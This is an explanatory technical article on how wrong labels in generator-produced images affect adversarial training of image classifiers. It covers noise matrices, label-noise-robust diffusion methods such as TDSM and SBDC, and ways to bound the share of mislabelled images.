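# Wrong labels in generated training data and their effect on adversarial training

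## Adversarial training, generated data and label noise

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered with small, carefully chosen changes so that the classifier gets them wrong. It needs far more images than ordinary training does. Since about 2021, researchers have met much of that need with generative models, which produce new images that resemble their training images. Each generated image goes into the classifier's training set with a label saying what it supposedly shows. The label is either another classifier's guess or the class requested from the generator, and some labels are wrong.

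Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

To a classifier, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The attacker may alter all of them, but only up to a limit ε. The usual limit is 8/255: no colour value may move by more than eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, about 3 per cent of the range. The perturbation ball around an image x is the set of all images within that limit:

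$$B(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The subscript ∞ means that the distance is the largest single change. Some experiments use Euclidean distance instead, with a limit of 128/255. The change is usually hard to see, and the method relies on the true class staying the same everywhere in the ball.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ of a network so as to lower its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst image in each ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

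$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(f_\theta(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

Here y is the label and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network f assigns to class y. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

For a deep network the inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For one image it runs as follows:

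1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every colour value, the direction of change that would raise the loss.
3. Move every colour value a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Wherever a value has left the ball, set it back to the edge. Then return to step 2.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) perturbed each image in ten steps of 2/255, a common choice. The trainer then updates the weights using the perturbed image instead of the original. A round of this training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

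PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but at almost the same loss, with no outliers. If much worse points exist, methods that follow gradients seem unlikely to reach them. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2 per cent on unaltered images, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on those images by about eight points.

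TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, lets the trainer choose how much to pay. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: the inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and those that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

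$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)\;+\;\beta\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the class probabilities for x differ from those for the perturbed x', and is zero when they are the same. Zhang and colleagues wrote the second term with a general loss and a weight 1/λ; later work adopted the notation KL and β. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the two arguments of the divergence in the opposite order, which the original paper allows. The label y appears only in the first term, so the attack in TRADES pushes the network's output away from its prediction for x, whereas the attack in plain adversarial training pushes the output away from the label.

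When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.5 to 50.6 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3 to 81.7 per cent. They also give a toy example of a complete conflict between accuracy and robustness, in which the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the strips makes no mistakes on unaltered points, but an attacker can push every point into the next strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can increase its error rate.

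### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, because a classifier may get an image right under a weak attack but wrong under a stronger one. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and in the early years it was often far above the true value.

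The standard test is now AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten points.

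A single attack is not enough to test robustness. One model kept 89.5 per cent accuracy against the first version of PGD but zero against the second, which differs mainly in the loss it maximises. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a model's accuracy against it is still an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

### Why robust training needs more data

A network can learn to withstand attacks on its training images and still fail when new images are attacked. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their adversarially trained network fitted the training set even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47 per cent, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87 per cent, so nearly all of the failure to generalise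 was in its robustness to attack.

To find out whether better algorithms could close the gap, they turned to a case simple enough for proofs. Two classes of points in d dimensions form two round Gaussian clouds, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. The clouds are spread so that one labelled point is enough for ordinary classification: a linear classifier that takes this point as its estimate of the centre will, with high probability, be wrong on at most 1 per cent of new points. Now let an attacker change every coordinate by up to ε, where ε is more than tiny but still small next to the distance between the clouds. The number n of labelled points needed for the same result then satisfies, for some constants c and c',

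$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, however much computing power it has.

The reason is that the linear classifier's estimate of the centre contains a random error in each coordinate. On an ordinary new point, these errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up all d coordinates. An attacker can shift each coordinate against the sign of its weight, so that every error adds to the damage instead. The only remedy is to make the errors smaller by averaging over more points. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. Photographs are not Gaussian clouds, though, and the constants are unspecified, so this figure gives only a rough idea of the size of the gap.

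The need for extra data also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which each coordinate has only two possible values, similar to the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits. In that model, a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two removes the attack's changes, and one labelled point is again enough. Rounding also helped on real MNIST digits but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

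### From scraped images to generated ones

The first large supply of extra images came from the web. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and used a classifier to label them. Robust accuracy reached 62.5 per cent, against 57.4 for an earlier method based on pre-training, though the 62.5 fell to 59.5 when later measured with AutoAttack. The paper also replaced the labels on part of SVHN with a classifier's labels, and robustness barely fell. It concluded that most of the benefit came from the extra images and little from the extra labels.

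This supply ended in the summer of 2020, when the makers of Tiny Images permanently withdrew the dataset and asked other researchers to stop using it. They had collected the images automatically by sending more than 53,000 nouns from the lexical database WordNet to internet search engines, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. Some of the nouns were slurs, and some of the images were offensive. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the makers said the images were too many and too small for anyone to clean the dataset reliably by hand.

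*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) gave the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 65.9 per cent with extra data, and 57.1 per cent for the same model without it. The paper proposed training a generative model on the 50,000 original images alone and sampling any number of new ones. It is not obvious that this should work, since the generator was trained only on images already available to the classifier. The paper's explanation was that robust training benefits from images that are varied and differ from the originals, while the usual cropping and recolouring produce images too close to them. Even very blurry samples from a Gaussian fitted to each class helped a little. Samples from a good generator closed the gap between the two figures, and later records came from using the same method on a larger scale.

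Two kinds of generator matter most here. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other: one turns random numbers into images, and the other learns to tell these images from real photographs. (The word "adversarial" in this name has nothing to do with adversarial examples.) A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to real images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over roughly 20 steps in recent versions. Gowal and colleagues compared two GANs, a diffusion model and a generator of another type, and found that samples from the diffusion model covered the range of real images best. Both GANs and diffusion models can generate images without instructions or be class-conditional, meaning that the user names a class and the model produces an image meant to belong to it.

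The usual measure of generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, researchers pass the real and the generated images through a recognition network called Inception, summarise each set of outputs by its mean and covariance, and calculate the distance between the two summaries. A lower FID means the two sets are closer. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) cites an FID of 3.17 for the early diffusion model DDPM and 1.97 for its successor EDM. The calculation does not use labels, so a low FID is no evidence that the images labelled "cat" show cats.

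### Label noise

An assigned label is the label that an image carries in the training set, right or wrong. Label noise is the presence of assigned labels that differ from the true class, and the noise rate η is the fraction of images for which they differ. The transition matrix T records where the errors go. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an image of true class i carries the label j:

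$$T_{ij}=P(\text{assigned}=j \mid \text{true}=i),\qquad \eta=\sum_i \pi_i\,(1-T_{ii})$$

where π_i is the share of images whose true class is i. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label.

Suppose a set contains equal numbers of cats, dogs and trucks. Two quite different matrices can have the same noise rate:

| True class | Uniform: "cat" | "dog" | "truck" | Structured: "cat" | "dog" | "truck" |
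|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

η is 0.2 under both uniform and structured noise. Under uniform noise, a mislabelled image is equally likely to get any of the wrong labels, so a mislabelled cat is as likely to be called a "truck" as a "dog". Under structured noise, the errors are concentrated in certain classes. In this example, every truck is labelled correctly, but 30 per cent of the images labelled "cat" are dogs.

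A noise matrix averages over all the images of a class, so it doesn't show which kinds of image are mislabelled. For example, 3,000 of 10,000 cat images might be labelled "dog". If the errors are random, about 70% of the labels in any group of similar cats are right, and a classifier can in principle learn from the majority. If the 3,000 are all the cats seen from behind, every label in that group is wrong, and more images of the same kind only reinforce the error. Such image-dependent noise also counts as structured. All of these definitions assume that an image has a true class, which is doubtful for a blurry generated image that is half cat and half dog.

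Wang and colleagues trained on up to 50 million generated images, and Bartoldson and colleagues on 300 million. A noise rate of 1 per cent would put 500,000 wrong labels among the 50 million, ten times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Checking all 50 million images at one per second would take almost 14,000 hours, and nobody has done so. How many of these labels are wrong, and how do the wrong ones affect a classifier that must give the same answer across an entire perturbation ball?

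## How generated images come to carry wrong labels

The label on a generated image is either a classifier's guess or the class requested from the generator. Most wrong labels occur because the classifier misclassified the image or, with a requested class, because the generator didn't produce what the user asked for. Both methods also start from a dataset that people labelled, and they can pass on its mistakes.

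### Labels from a classifier

Gowal and colleagues let a classifier do the labelling. For CIFAR-10 the procedure was this:

1. Take a diffusion model trained on the 50,000 training images without their labels. Such a model is unconditional, so nobody can ask it for a particular class.
2. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the same 50,000 images with their labels.
3. Sample images from the generator and give each one the class that the classifier predicts. Continue until every class has 100,000 images, one million in all.
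4. Train the robust classifier on batches that mix original and generated images.

A pseudo-label is a label predicted by a classifier. The labelling classifier here was a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, which classified 95.68 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The same architecture reached 96.54 per cent on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but only 79.98 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred classes. So even on real photographs, about one CIFAR-100 pseudo-label in five would be wrong.

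These accuracies hold for test photographs, which come from the same source as the photographs that the classifier learned from. Generated images come from a slightly different distribution. To estimate the difference, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 generated ones, and found the nearest neighbour of each generated image, measuring distance by the outputs of the Inception network. If generated images were just like real ones, a third of these neighbours should come from each set. For the diffusion model, 29.3 per cent came from the training set, 29.2 per cent from the test set and 41.5 per cent from the other generated images. For BigGAN, one of the two GANs, 70.2 per cent came from the other generated images. Diffusion samples are therefore similar to the photographs but somewhat different from them, and BigGAN samples either differ more or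 resemble one another too much. The distance measure is rough, as Gowal and colleagues admit. Still, there is little reason to expect the classifier to be exactly as accurate on generated images as on the test set, and some reason to expect it to be less accurate.

The blurry samples from a Gaussian fitted to each class are an extreme case. More than 99 per cent of them had another blurry sample as their nearest neighbour. The classifier labelled these images too, although the class of each was already known from the Gaussian that produced it. A wrong label is hard to define for these samples, because Gowal and colleagues' theory defines a true class only for realistic images, and these are not realistic.

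The same theory lists conditions under which training on pseudo-labels would lose nothing. One is that the classifier labels every realistic image correctly, which a classifier with 95.68 per cent test accuracy does not do. Another is that the generator never produces an accidental adversarial example, meaning an unrealistic image that lies within ε of a realistic one but that the classifier puts in a different class. Training would then require two different labels within one perturbation ball. Gowal and colleagues think such images are unlikely, since even strong attackers without access to a network's internals need thousands of queries to find an adversarial example. That seems right for a generator that isn't designed to find inputs that fool the classifier.

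The quota of 100,000 images per class in step 3 counts pseudo-labels. If the classifier often mistakes dogs for cats, dogs fill part of the "cat" quota, and the generator keeps running until the "dog" quota is also full. The finished set has the same number of images for each assigned label, but the true classes may be unbalanced, and counting the labels will not reveal this.

Gowal and colleagues added a selection step for BigGAN and for a fourth type of generator, a variational autoencoder. They sampled five million images, scored each with the labelling classifier and kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images in each class. This step discards images that the classifier is unsure about, but it is unlikely to catch images that the classifier confidently mislabels, because the same network supplies both the label and the score.

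### Labels from the requested class

Wang and colleagues dropped the labelling classifier. They generated images with EDM, a class-conditional diffusion model trained on the training images and their labels, and labelled each image with the class they had requested. Gowal and colleagues had already done this for TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of the photograph collection ImageNet, for which a class-conditional model was available.

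Wang and colleagues used a classifier only after generating the images, and only for some of the sets. To build their sets of one million CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images, they generated five million, scored every image with an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet, and kept the top 20 per cent of each class. They used every generated image for larger CIFAR sets and for SVHN and TinyImageNet sets of any size. The 50 million images behind their best CIFAR-10 results therefore went into training without any check on whether each image matched its label.

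The original photographs dilute the wrong labels a little. Wang and colleagues filled 30 per cent of every CIFAR batch with original images when they had one million generated ones, and 20 per cent when they had more. With the larger sets, then, the noise rate that the classifier meets in training is

$$\eta_{\text{batch}} = 0.2\,\eta_{\text{original}} + 0.8\,\eta_{\text{generated}}$$

The size of the generated set also affects how often the network trains on a given wrong label. Wang and colleagues count 50,000 images as one epoch, regardless of how many they have generated. In a run of 400 epochs with one million generated images, the network trains on 35,000 of them per epoch, or 14 million in total, so each is used about 14 times. In a run of 1,600 epochs with 50 million generated images, the total is 64 million, so each is used only once or twice. The network has far less opportunity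 to memorise a wrong label in the second run, even if the noise rate is the same.

### Missed requests and unclear images

A diffusion model asked for a cat can produce something else because it settles on the content of an image gradually. Nguyen Cong, Tran Bao and Hoang-Thanh (2025), in *Guiding Noisy Label Conditional Diffusion Models with Score-based Discriminator Correction*, divide the process into three phases. In the first phase, the image is almost pure noise, and the requested class has hardly any influence on how it changes. In the middle phase, several classes are still possible and pull the image in different directions. In the last phase, the content has settled, and only details change.

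Researchers tracked when an image's class becomes settled, using CIFAR-10 models they had deliberately trained with some wrong labels. At each of 18 sampling steps, a classifier labeled the model's implicit estimate of the finished image. The researchers recorded how often that label matched the requested class and how often it changed from one step to the next. Changes were most frequent in the middle phase of sampling and rare afterward, so an image classified as a dog at the end of that phase will almost always end as a dog, even if the user requested something else.

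Sampling with too few steps can produce wrong labels as well as poor detail. The ideal path from noise to image is a continuous curve, which the sampler approximates with a limited number of straight steps. With few steps, only a handful fall in the phase when the class is decided, and one coarse step there can move the image towards the wrong class or leave it between two.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, by Peng and Jin (2025), gives a rough measure of how often a generator produces an image of the wrong class. They trained a class-conditional EDM on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, requested classes at random, and classified the results with a separate ResNet-18. The classifier's label matched the requested class for 94.1 per cent of the images. A ResNet-18 also misclassifies nearly 5 per cent of real test images, so classifier errors could account for most of the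 mismatches. On CIFAR-100 only 65.2 per cent matched, against 79.0 per cent accuracy on real images, and a gap of 14 points is harder to explain by classifier errors. Their generator was fairly small, though, with 15.7 million weights and an FID of 3.49. The much better EDM models used in research on adversarial training probably produce the wrong class less often.

Some generated images show no class clearly, such as a half-cat, half-dog, and neither labelling method can label them "none of these". A classifier must pick one of the ten classes, and an image generated for a requested class keeps that label whatever it shows. Whether such a label counts as wrong depends on what a person would accept, so any exact noise rate for generated data is partly a matter of convention.

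Text-to-image generators take a written description instead of a class number, so ambiguous class names can also cause wrong labels. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. A user who builds a training set for either class with the prompt "a photo of a crane" will get images of both, and some will have the wrong label. "Mouse" in CIFAR-100 means the animal, but a generator may well produce images of the computer accessory. These errors are highly structured because they fall on a few classes and the wrong images all look alike. A longer prompt, such as "a crane, a wading bird", usually fixes the problem. EDM, as Wang and colleagues used it, avoids the problem because it takes a class number, which the model links only to the training images with that label.

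### Errors inherited from the original labels

That immunity has a price: if some of the training images carried the wrong index, the generator learns the wrong content for it. Suppose that 30 per cent of the training images labelled "cat" are dogs. A generator that learns perfectly what "cat" images look like will then produce dogs in 30 per cent of the cases in which someone asks for a cat. Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, write this as a mixture. With ỹ for the assigned label and y for the true class,

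$$p(x\mid \tilde y)=\sum_y S_{\tilde y y}\;p(x\mid y),\qquad S_{\tilde y y}=P(\text{true}=y\mid\text{assigned}=\tilde y)$$

The matrix S contains the same information as the transition matrix T, read in the other direction. T tells which labels the cats receive, and S tells which animals the label "cat" covers. With π for the shares of the true classes, Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j\,T_{ji}}{\sum_k \pi_k\,T_{ki}}$$

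The formula assumes that errors depend only on the true class and not on the individual image.

A perfect generator produces images with the same noise rate as its training set if users request each class as often as its label occurs in that set. The number of wrong labels still grows with the number of images generated.

FID, which ignores labels, can't detect any of this. When we add up the mixtures over every label, the errors cancel:

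$$\sum_{\tilde y} P(\tilde y)\,p(x\mid \tilde y)=p(x)$$

The generated set still contains the right proportion of cat and dog images when their labels are swapped. In principle, a generator could be trained on thoroughly scrambled labels and still achieve a perfect FID.

Peng and Jin came close to showing this in practice. They trained EDM models on CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of incorrect labels, up to as many as there were correct ones, drawing each incorrect label at random from the nine wrong classes. They lengthened training in proportion so that every model saw the same number of correct labels. The table's agreement column gives the share of generated images that the ResNet-18 placed in the requested class. The last column is calculated from the mixture formula, assuming that the generator reproduces exactly the errors in its training labels and otherwise misses the requested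 class as often as it did when trained on correct labels.

| Incorrect labels per 100 correct | Noise rate | FID | Agreement with request | Agreement if errors are only inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.49 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 3.68 | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| 30 | 23.1% | 3.66 | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 3.66 | 57.9% | 62.9% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 3.62 | 40.6% | 47.4% |

FID rose from 3.49 to 3.62, while agreement fell by more than half. On CIFAR-100, FID rose from 5.38 to 6.28 and agreement fell from 65.2 to 17.0 per cent.

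The last two columns show that the generator did worse than inheritance alone would predict. The difference is small at low noise rates and reaches about seven points at 50 per cent. It is much larger on CIFAR-100, where the mixture formula predicts about 33 per cent agreement at the highest noise rate, nearly twice what Peng and Jin measured. Wrong labels apparently also weaken the link between class and image in general, so the requested class has less effect on the image generated.

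Peng and Jin's explanation is that a class label contains far less information than the image it is supposed to determine, which makes the link between them easy to disrupt. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect and doesn't really test it. They found that corrupted training data harmed a language model that summarises long articles less than one that translates short sentences. However, the corruption was in the output those models had to learn, whereas in the image generator it was in the input.

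Classifiers were much less sensitive to random label errors, which matters for the choice between the two labelling methods. When Peng and Jin trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of errors, its test accuracy fell from 95.3 to 95.1 per cent at the 9.1 per cent noise rate, and to 85.4 per cent when half the labels were wrong. The generator's agreement fell by about 10 and 53 points at the same noise rates. This difference is expected because a classifier only has to name the most likely class, so it can be right as long as correct labels outnumber each kind of wrong one, while a generator has to reproduce the whole range of images it saw under a label, including the mislabelled ones. If the original labels contain random errors, a classifier trained on them will tend to correct the errors, and a class-conditional generator will tend to copy them.

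The advantage disappears when the errors are systematic enough. Peng and Jin repeated the classifier experiment with structured noise, in which every wrong label was the next class on the list. At low error rates, the classifier performed as well as it had with random errors. When half the labels were wrong, its accuracy was 40.7 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent with random errors. This is to be expected, because each class then had two equally common labels and the classifier had no majority to learn from.

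*Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) seems to conflict with this. The paper describes more than 50 conditional diffusion models trained on ImageNet and on a large set of captioned web images, with some labels or captions deliberately corrupted. Slight corruption made the generated images better and more varied. The paper also proves, for a simplified case in which the data form a mixture of Gaussians, that slight corruption increases the diversity of the output and brings its distribution closer to the true one.

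The two findings are compatible, because an image can be good even if its label is wrong. Na and colleagues trained EDM on CIFAR-10 after relabelling 40 per cent of the images as a similar class. The Inception Score, which rewards images that are varied and easy to recognise, was 10.09, slightly above the 10.03 of a model trained on the original labels. But the average FID within each class worsened from 10.2 to 15.2. It is unclear whether the benefit extends to CIFAR-10, where the smallest share of wrong labels that Peng and Jin tested, 9.1 per cent, worsened FID from 3.49 to 3.68. Slightly corrupted training data might suit someone who only wants pictures to look at. The variety could also be useful for adversarial training, but only if the labels come from somewhere other than the class requested from the generator.

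### Generators that tolerate wrong labels

If the errors in the training labels follow a known pattern, a generator can in principle learn to correct for them. Na and colleagues were the first to work out how to do this for diffusion models. Their method depends on the score, the quantity a diffusion model learns. For a noisy image x_t at noise level t and a class y, the score is the gradient ∇ log p_t(x_t | y). It gives the direction of change that makes the image more probable for that class. Sampling follows this direction from pure noise to a finished image. If some training labels are wrong, ordinary training converges on the score for the assigned label ỹ, and sampling with that score produces the mixture described above.

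The mixture formula also holds for noisy images. Taking its logarithm and differentiating gives a relation between the score that ordinary training learns and the scores that we want:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid\tilde y)=\sum_y w_y\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid y),\qquad w_y=\frac{S_{\tilde y y}\;p_t(x_t\mid y)}{p_t(x_t\mid\tilde y)}$$

The noisy-label score is a weighted average of the clean-label scores. The weight on the score for class y, w_y, is the probability that the true class is y, given the assigned label and the noisy image.

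The weights therefore change as the image takes shape. Na and colleagues illustrate this with two clouds of points and labels that are right 80 per cent of the time. When the noise is strong, a point's position gives no information about its class, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. When little noise is left, the position shows which cloud the point belongs to, and that cloud's weight is close to 1 regardless of the label. Most of the damage thus happens at high noise levels, where the wrong class gets a fifth of the weight.

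Their corrected method is called transition-aware weighted denoising score matching (TDSM). Ordinary training takes an image x, adds noise, and adjusts the network's output s_θ for the assigned label until it points back towards x. TDSM instead adjusts the weighted average of the outputs for all classes. Apart from a factor that balances the noise levels, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_y w_y\,s_\theta(x_t,y,t)-\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid x)\Big\|^2$$

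When an image of a dog is labelled "cat", ordinary training requires the network's "cat" output alone to fit the image, so that output learns something about dogs. Under TDSM, once the noisy image looks like a dog, nearly all the weight is on the "dog" output, and the "cat" output barely changes. Na and colleagues prove that if T is invertible, the network that minimises this loss outputs the clean-label scores. The condition is reasonable because if cats and dogs received the labels "cat" and "dog" in the same proportions, it would be impossible to tell from the labels which name belongs to which animal.

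To estimate the weights, Na and colleagues train a separate classifier to predict the assigned label of an image at any noise level, and combine its predictions with the inverse of S. Running the generator for every class would be slow, so the method skips classes whose weights don't exceed 0.01. For CIFAR images, only 1.3 weights on average exceed that threshold.

In their main tests, they randomly changed a known share of CIFAR-10 labels. They measured the results with class-wise FID, the average of the FIDs computed separately within each class, which rises when images appear under the wrong label. With 40 per cent of the labels wrong, class-wise FID was 30.5 with ordinary training and 15.9 with TDSM, compared with 10.2 for a model trained on the original labels. They also trained an ordinary classifier on the generated images and tested it on real ones. Its accuracy was 47.2 per cent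 with the uncorrected generator, 62.3 per cent with TDSM and 77.7 per cent with the original labels.

Na and colleagues also tried a simpler version that uses the fixed entries of S as weights at every noise level, instead of changing weights. They prove that it can't converge on the right scores, yet its class-wise FID was 16.3, and a classifier trained on its images reached 63.5 per cent accuracy, slightly better than with full TDSM. Most of the practical gain seems to come from knowing which classes are mixed up, and how often. An estimate of the matrix from the noisy data worked equally well, so this knowledge needn't be exact or given in advance.

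The TDSM researchers also tested whether the standard labels contain errors. They trained on the unaltered CIFAR-10 labels but set TDSM to assume 5 per cent random errors. FID improved from 1.92 to 1.91, and three other measures of image quality improved by about 1 per cent or less. They take this as a sign that the benchmark has noisy labels. However, the differences are very small, and on CIFAR-100 the FID got worse, from 2.51 to 2.67. Their evidence from MNIST is better. The 15 training digits with labels to which the method gave the lowest confidence include some that are ambiguous or mislabelled.

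The test with real errors used Clothing-1M, a dataset of a million pictures of clothes from websites, of which only about 62 per cent have the right label. TDSM lowered FID from 6.67 to 4.94. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated images rose by only 1.3 points, from 46.5 to 47.8 per cent, far less than in the tests with artificial errors. One possible reason is that the method assumes errors depend only on the class, while real labelling errors often depend on the image, as in the example of the cats seen from behind.

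TDSM also works poorly when most labels are wrong. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (Chen, Dobbie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labels instead of reweighting them. Every image starts with an empty label. While the diffusion model trains, a small added component learns to predict the given labels from the model's internal features, and the running average of its predictions becomes the image's new label. Networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, so the early predictions are often better than the given labels. The updates have to stop before the component memorises the errors. The method also adds random noise to the new label, with the most noise when the image is nearly clean and none when the image is pure noise.

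Chen and colleagues tested this method on a toy problem with four classes of 2,000 points each in the plane, and it beat TDSM at every noise rate from 20 to 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, TDSM was no better than ordinary training, while their method reduced the average error in the coordinates by about 0.5. That noise rate is an odd test case, though. A formula in Peng and Jin's paper shows that if every error goes to one of the other three classes at random, labels carry no information when 75 per cent are wrong. At 80 per cent they carry almost none, so TDSM's failure there is unsurprising. The rate is also far higher than on CIFAR-10, where the generator and the classifier together produced only about 6 per cent disagreement with the original labels.

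Both methods require retraining the generator, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Nguyen Cong and colleagues' method, score-based discriminator correction (SBDC), changes only the sampling. An existing tool for detecting label errors first splits the training set into images whose labels are probably correct and images whose labels are probably wrong. A small network, the discriminator, then learns to tell matching image-label pairs from mismatched ones at every noise level. During sampling, the discriminator's gradient pushes the image towards a better match with the requested class. SBDC applies this push only in the middle phase, when the image's class is not yet settled, so sampling takes only slightly longer.

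The theorem that accompanies the method gives little assurance. It limits how far the discriminator's correction can be from the ideal one, but the limit is larger than the error from making no correction at all. The case for SBDC therefore rests on its experiments. On CIFAR-10 with random label errors, they gave these results (lower is better):

| Noise rate | Measure | Ordinary EDM | TDSM | SBDC |
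|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Class-wise FID | 38.6 | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| 50% | FID | 2.07 | 2.43 | 2.24 |
| 80% | Class-wise FID | 71.7 | 59.8 | 48.2 |
| 80% | FID | 2.15 | 2.25 | 2.30 |

SBDC has the best class-wise FID at both noise rates, though all three generators do badly at 80 per cent. The uncorrected generator has the best (lowest) ordinary FID at both rates, even when four in five of its training labels were wrong. Anyone who chose among the three by ordinary FID alone would therefore pick the generator whose images match their labels least.

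## Estimating and bounding the fraction of wrong labels

FID does not measure whether labels are correct, so estimating the fraction of wrong labels in a generated set requires comparing images with their labels. A classifier can check every image but makes its own mistakes. People are usually more reliable but can check only a small sample.

### Disagreement with a classifier

Run a classifier over the generated images and record how often its prediction differs from the assigned label. Call this rate d, and let e be the classifier's own error rate on the same images. The noise rate η then satisfies

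$$|d-e|\;\le\;\eta\;\le\;d+e$$

If an assigned label is wrong, the classifier's prediction can't match both the label and the true class, so it differs from at least one of them. The fraction of wrong labels η is therefore at most d + e, where d is the fraction of predictions that differ from the assigned label and e is the fraction that differ from the true class. The same reasoning gives d ≤ η + e and e ≤ η + d, which together imply η ≥ |d − e|.

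If a classifier disagrees with 4 per cent of the labels and is wrong on 3 per cent of the images, then between 1 and 7 per cent of the labels are wrong. The fraction is 1 per cent if all the classifier's errors fall on correctly labelled images, and 7 per cent if each error repeats a wrong label.

If classifier errors and label errors were independent, and both were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10, the noise rate would be (d − e)/(1 − 10e/9), or just over 1 per cent. But they are unlikely to be independent, because the classifier and the generator usually learned from the same photographs, and an image that is half cat and half dog can cause errors in both. If two of the three percentage points of classifier error came from repeating a wrong label, the noise rate would be 5 per cent.

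The bound is wide for Peng and Jin's generators. Their ResNet-18 assigned a class other than the requested one to 5.9 per cent of the generated CIFAR-10 images, and a ResNet-18 misclassified 4.7 per cent of real test images. If that error rate also held for generated images, between 1.2 and 10.6 per cent of the labels would be wrong. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 13.7 to 55.8 per cent.

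The check provides no information if the classifier it uses also assigned the labels. The classifier then agrees with every label, so d = 0 and the bound reduces to η = e, which is the number we were trying to find. Gowal and colleagues' pseudo-labelled sets have this problem if they are checked with the classifier that labelled them, so only a second classifier or a person can find their errors.

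Selection causes a similar problem. Wang and colleagues used a classifier to pick the images for their million-image sets, so that classifier will hardly ever disagree with the labels in them, and it makes the same mistake on most of the images that are labeled wrongly. A low d on such a set is also weak evidence about their unselected set of 50 million images.

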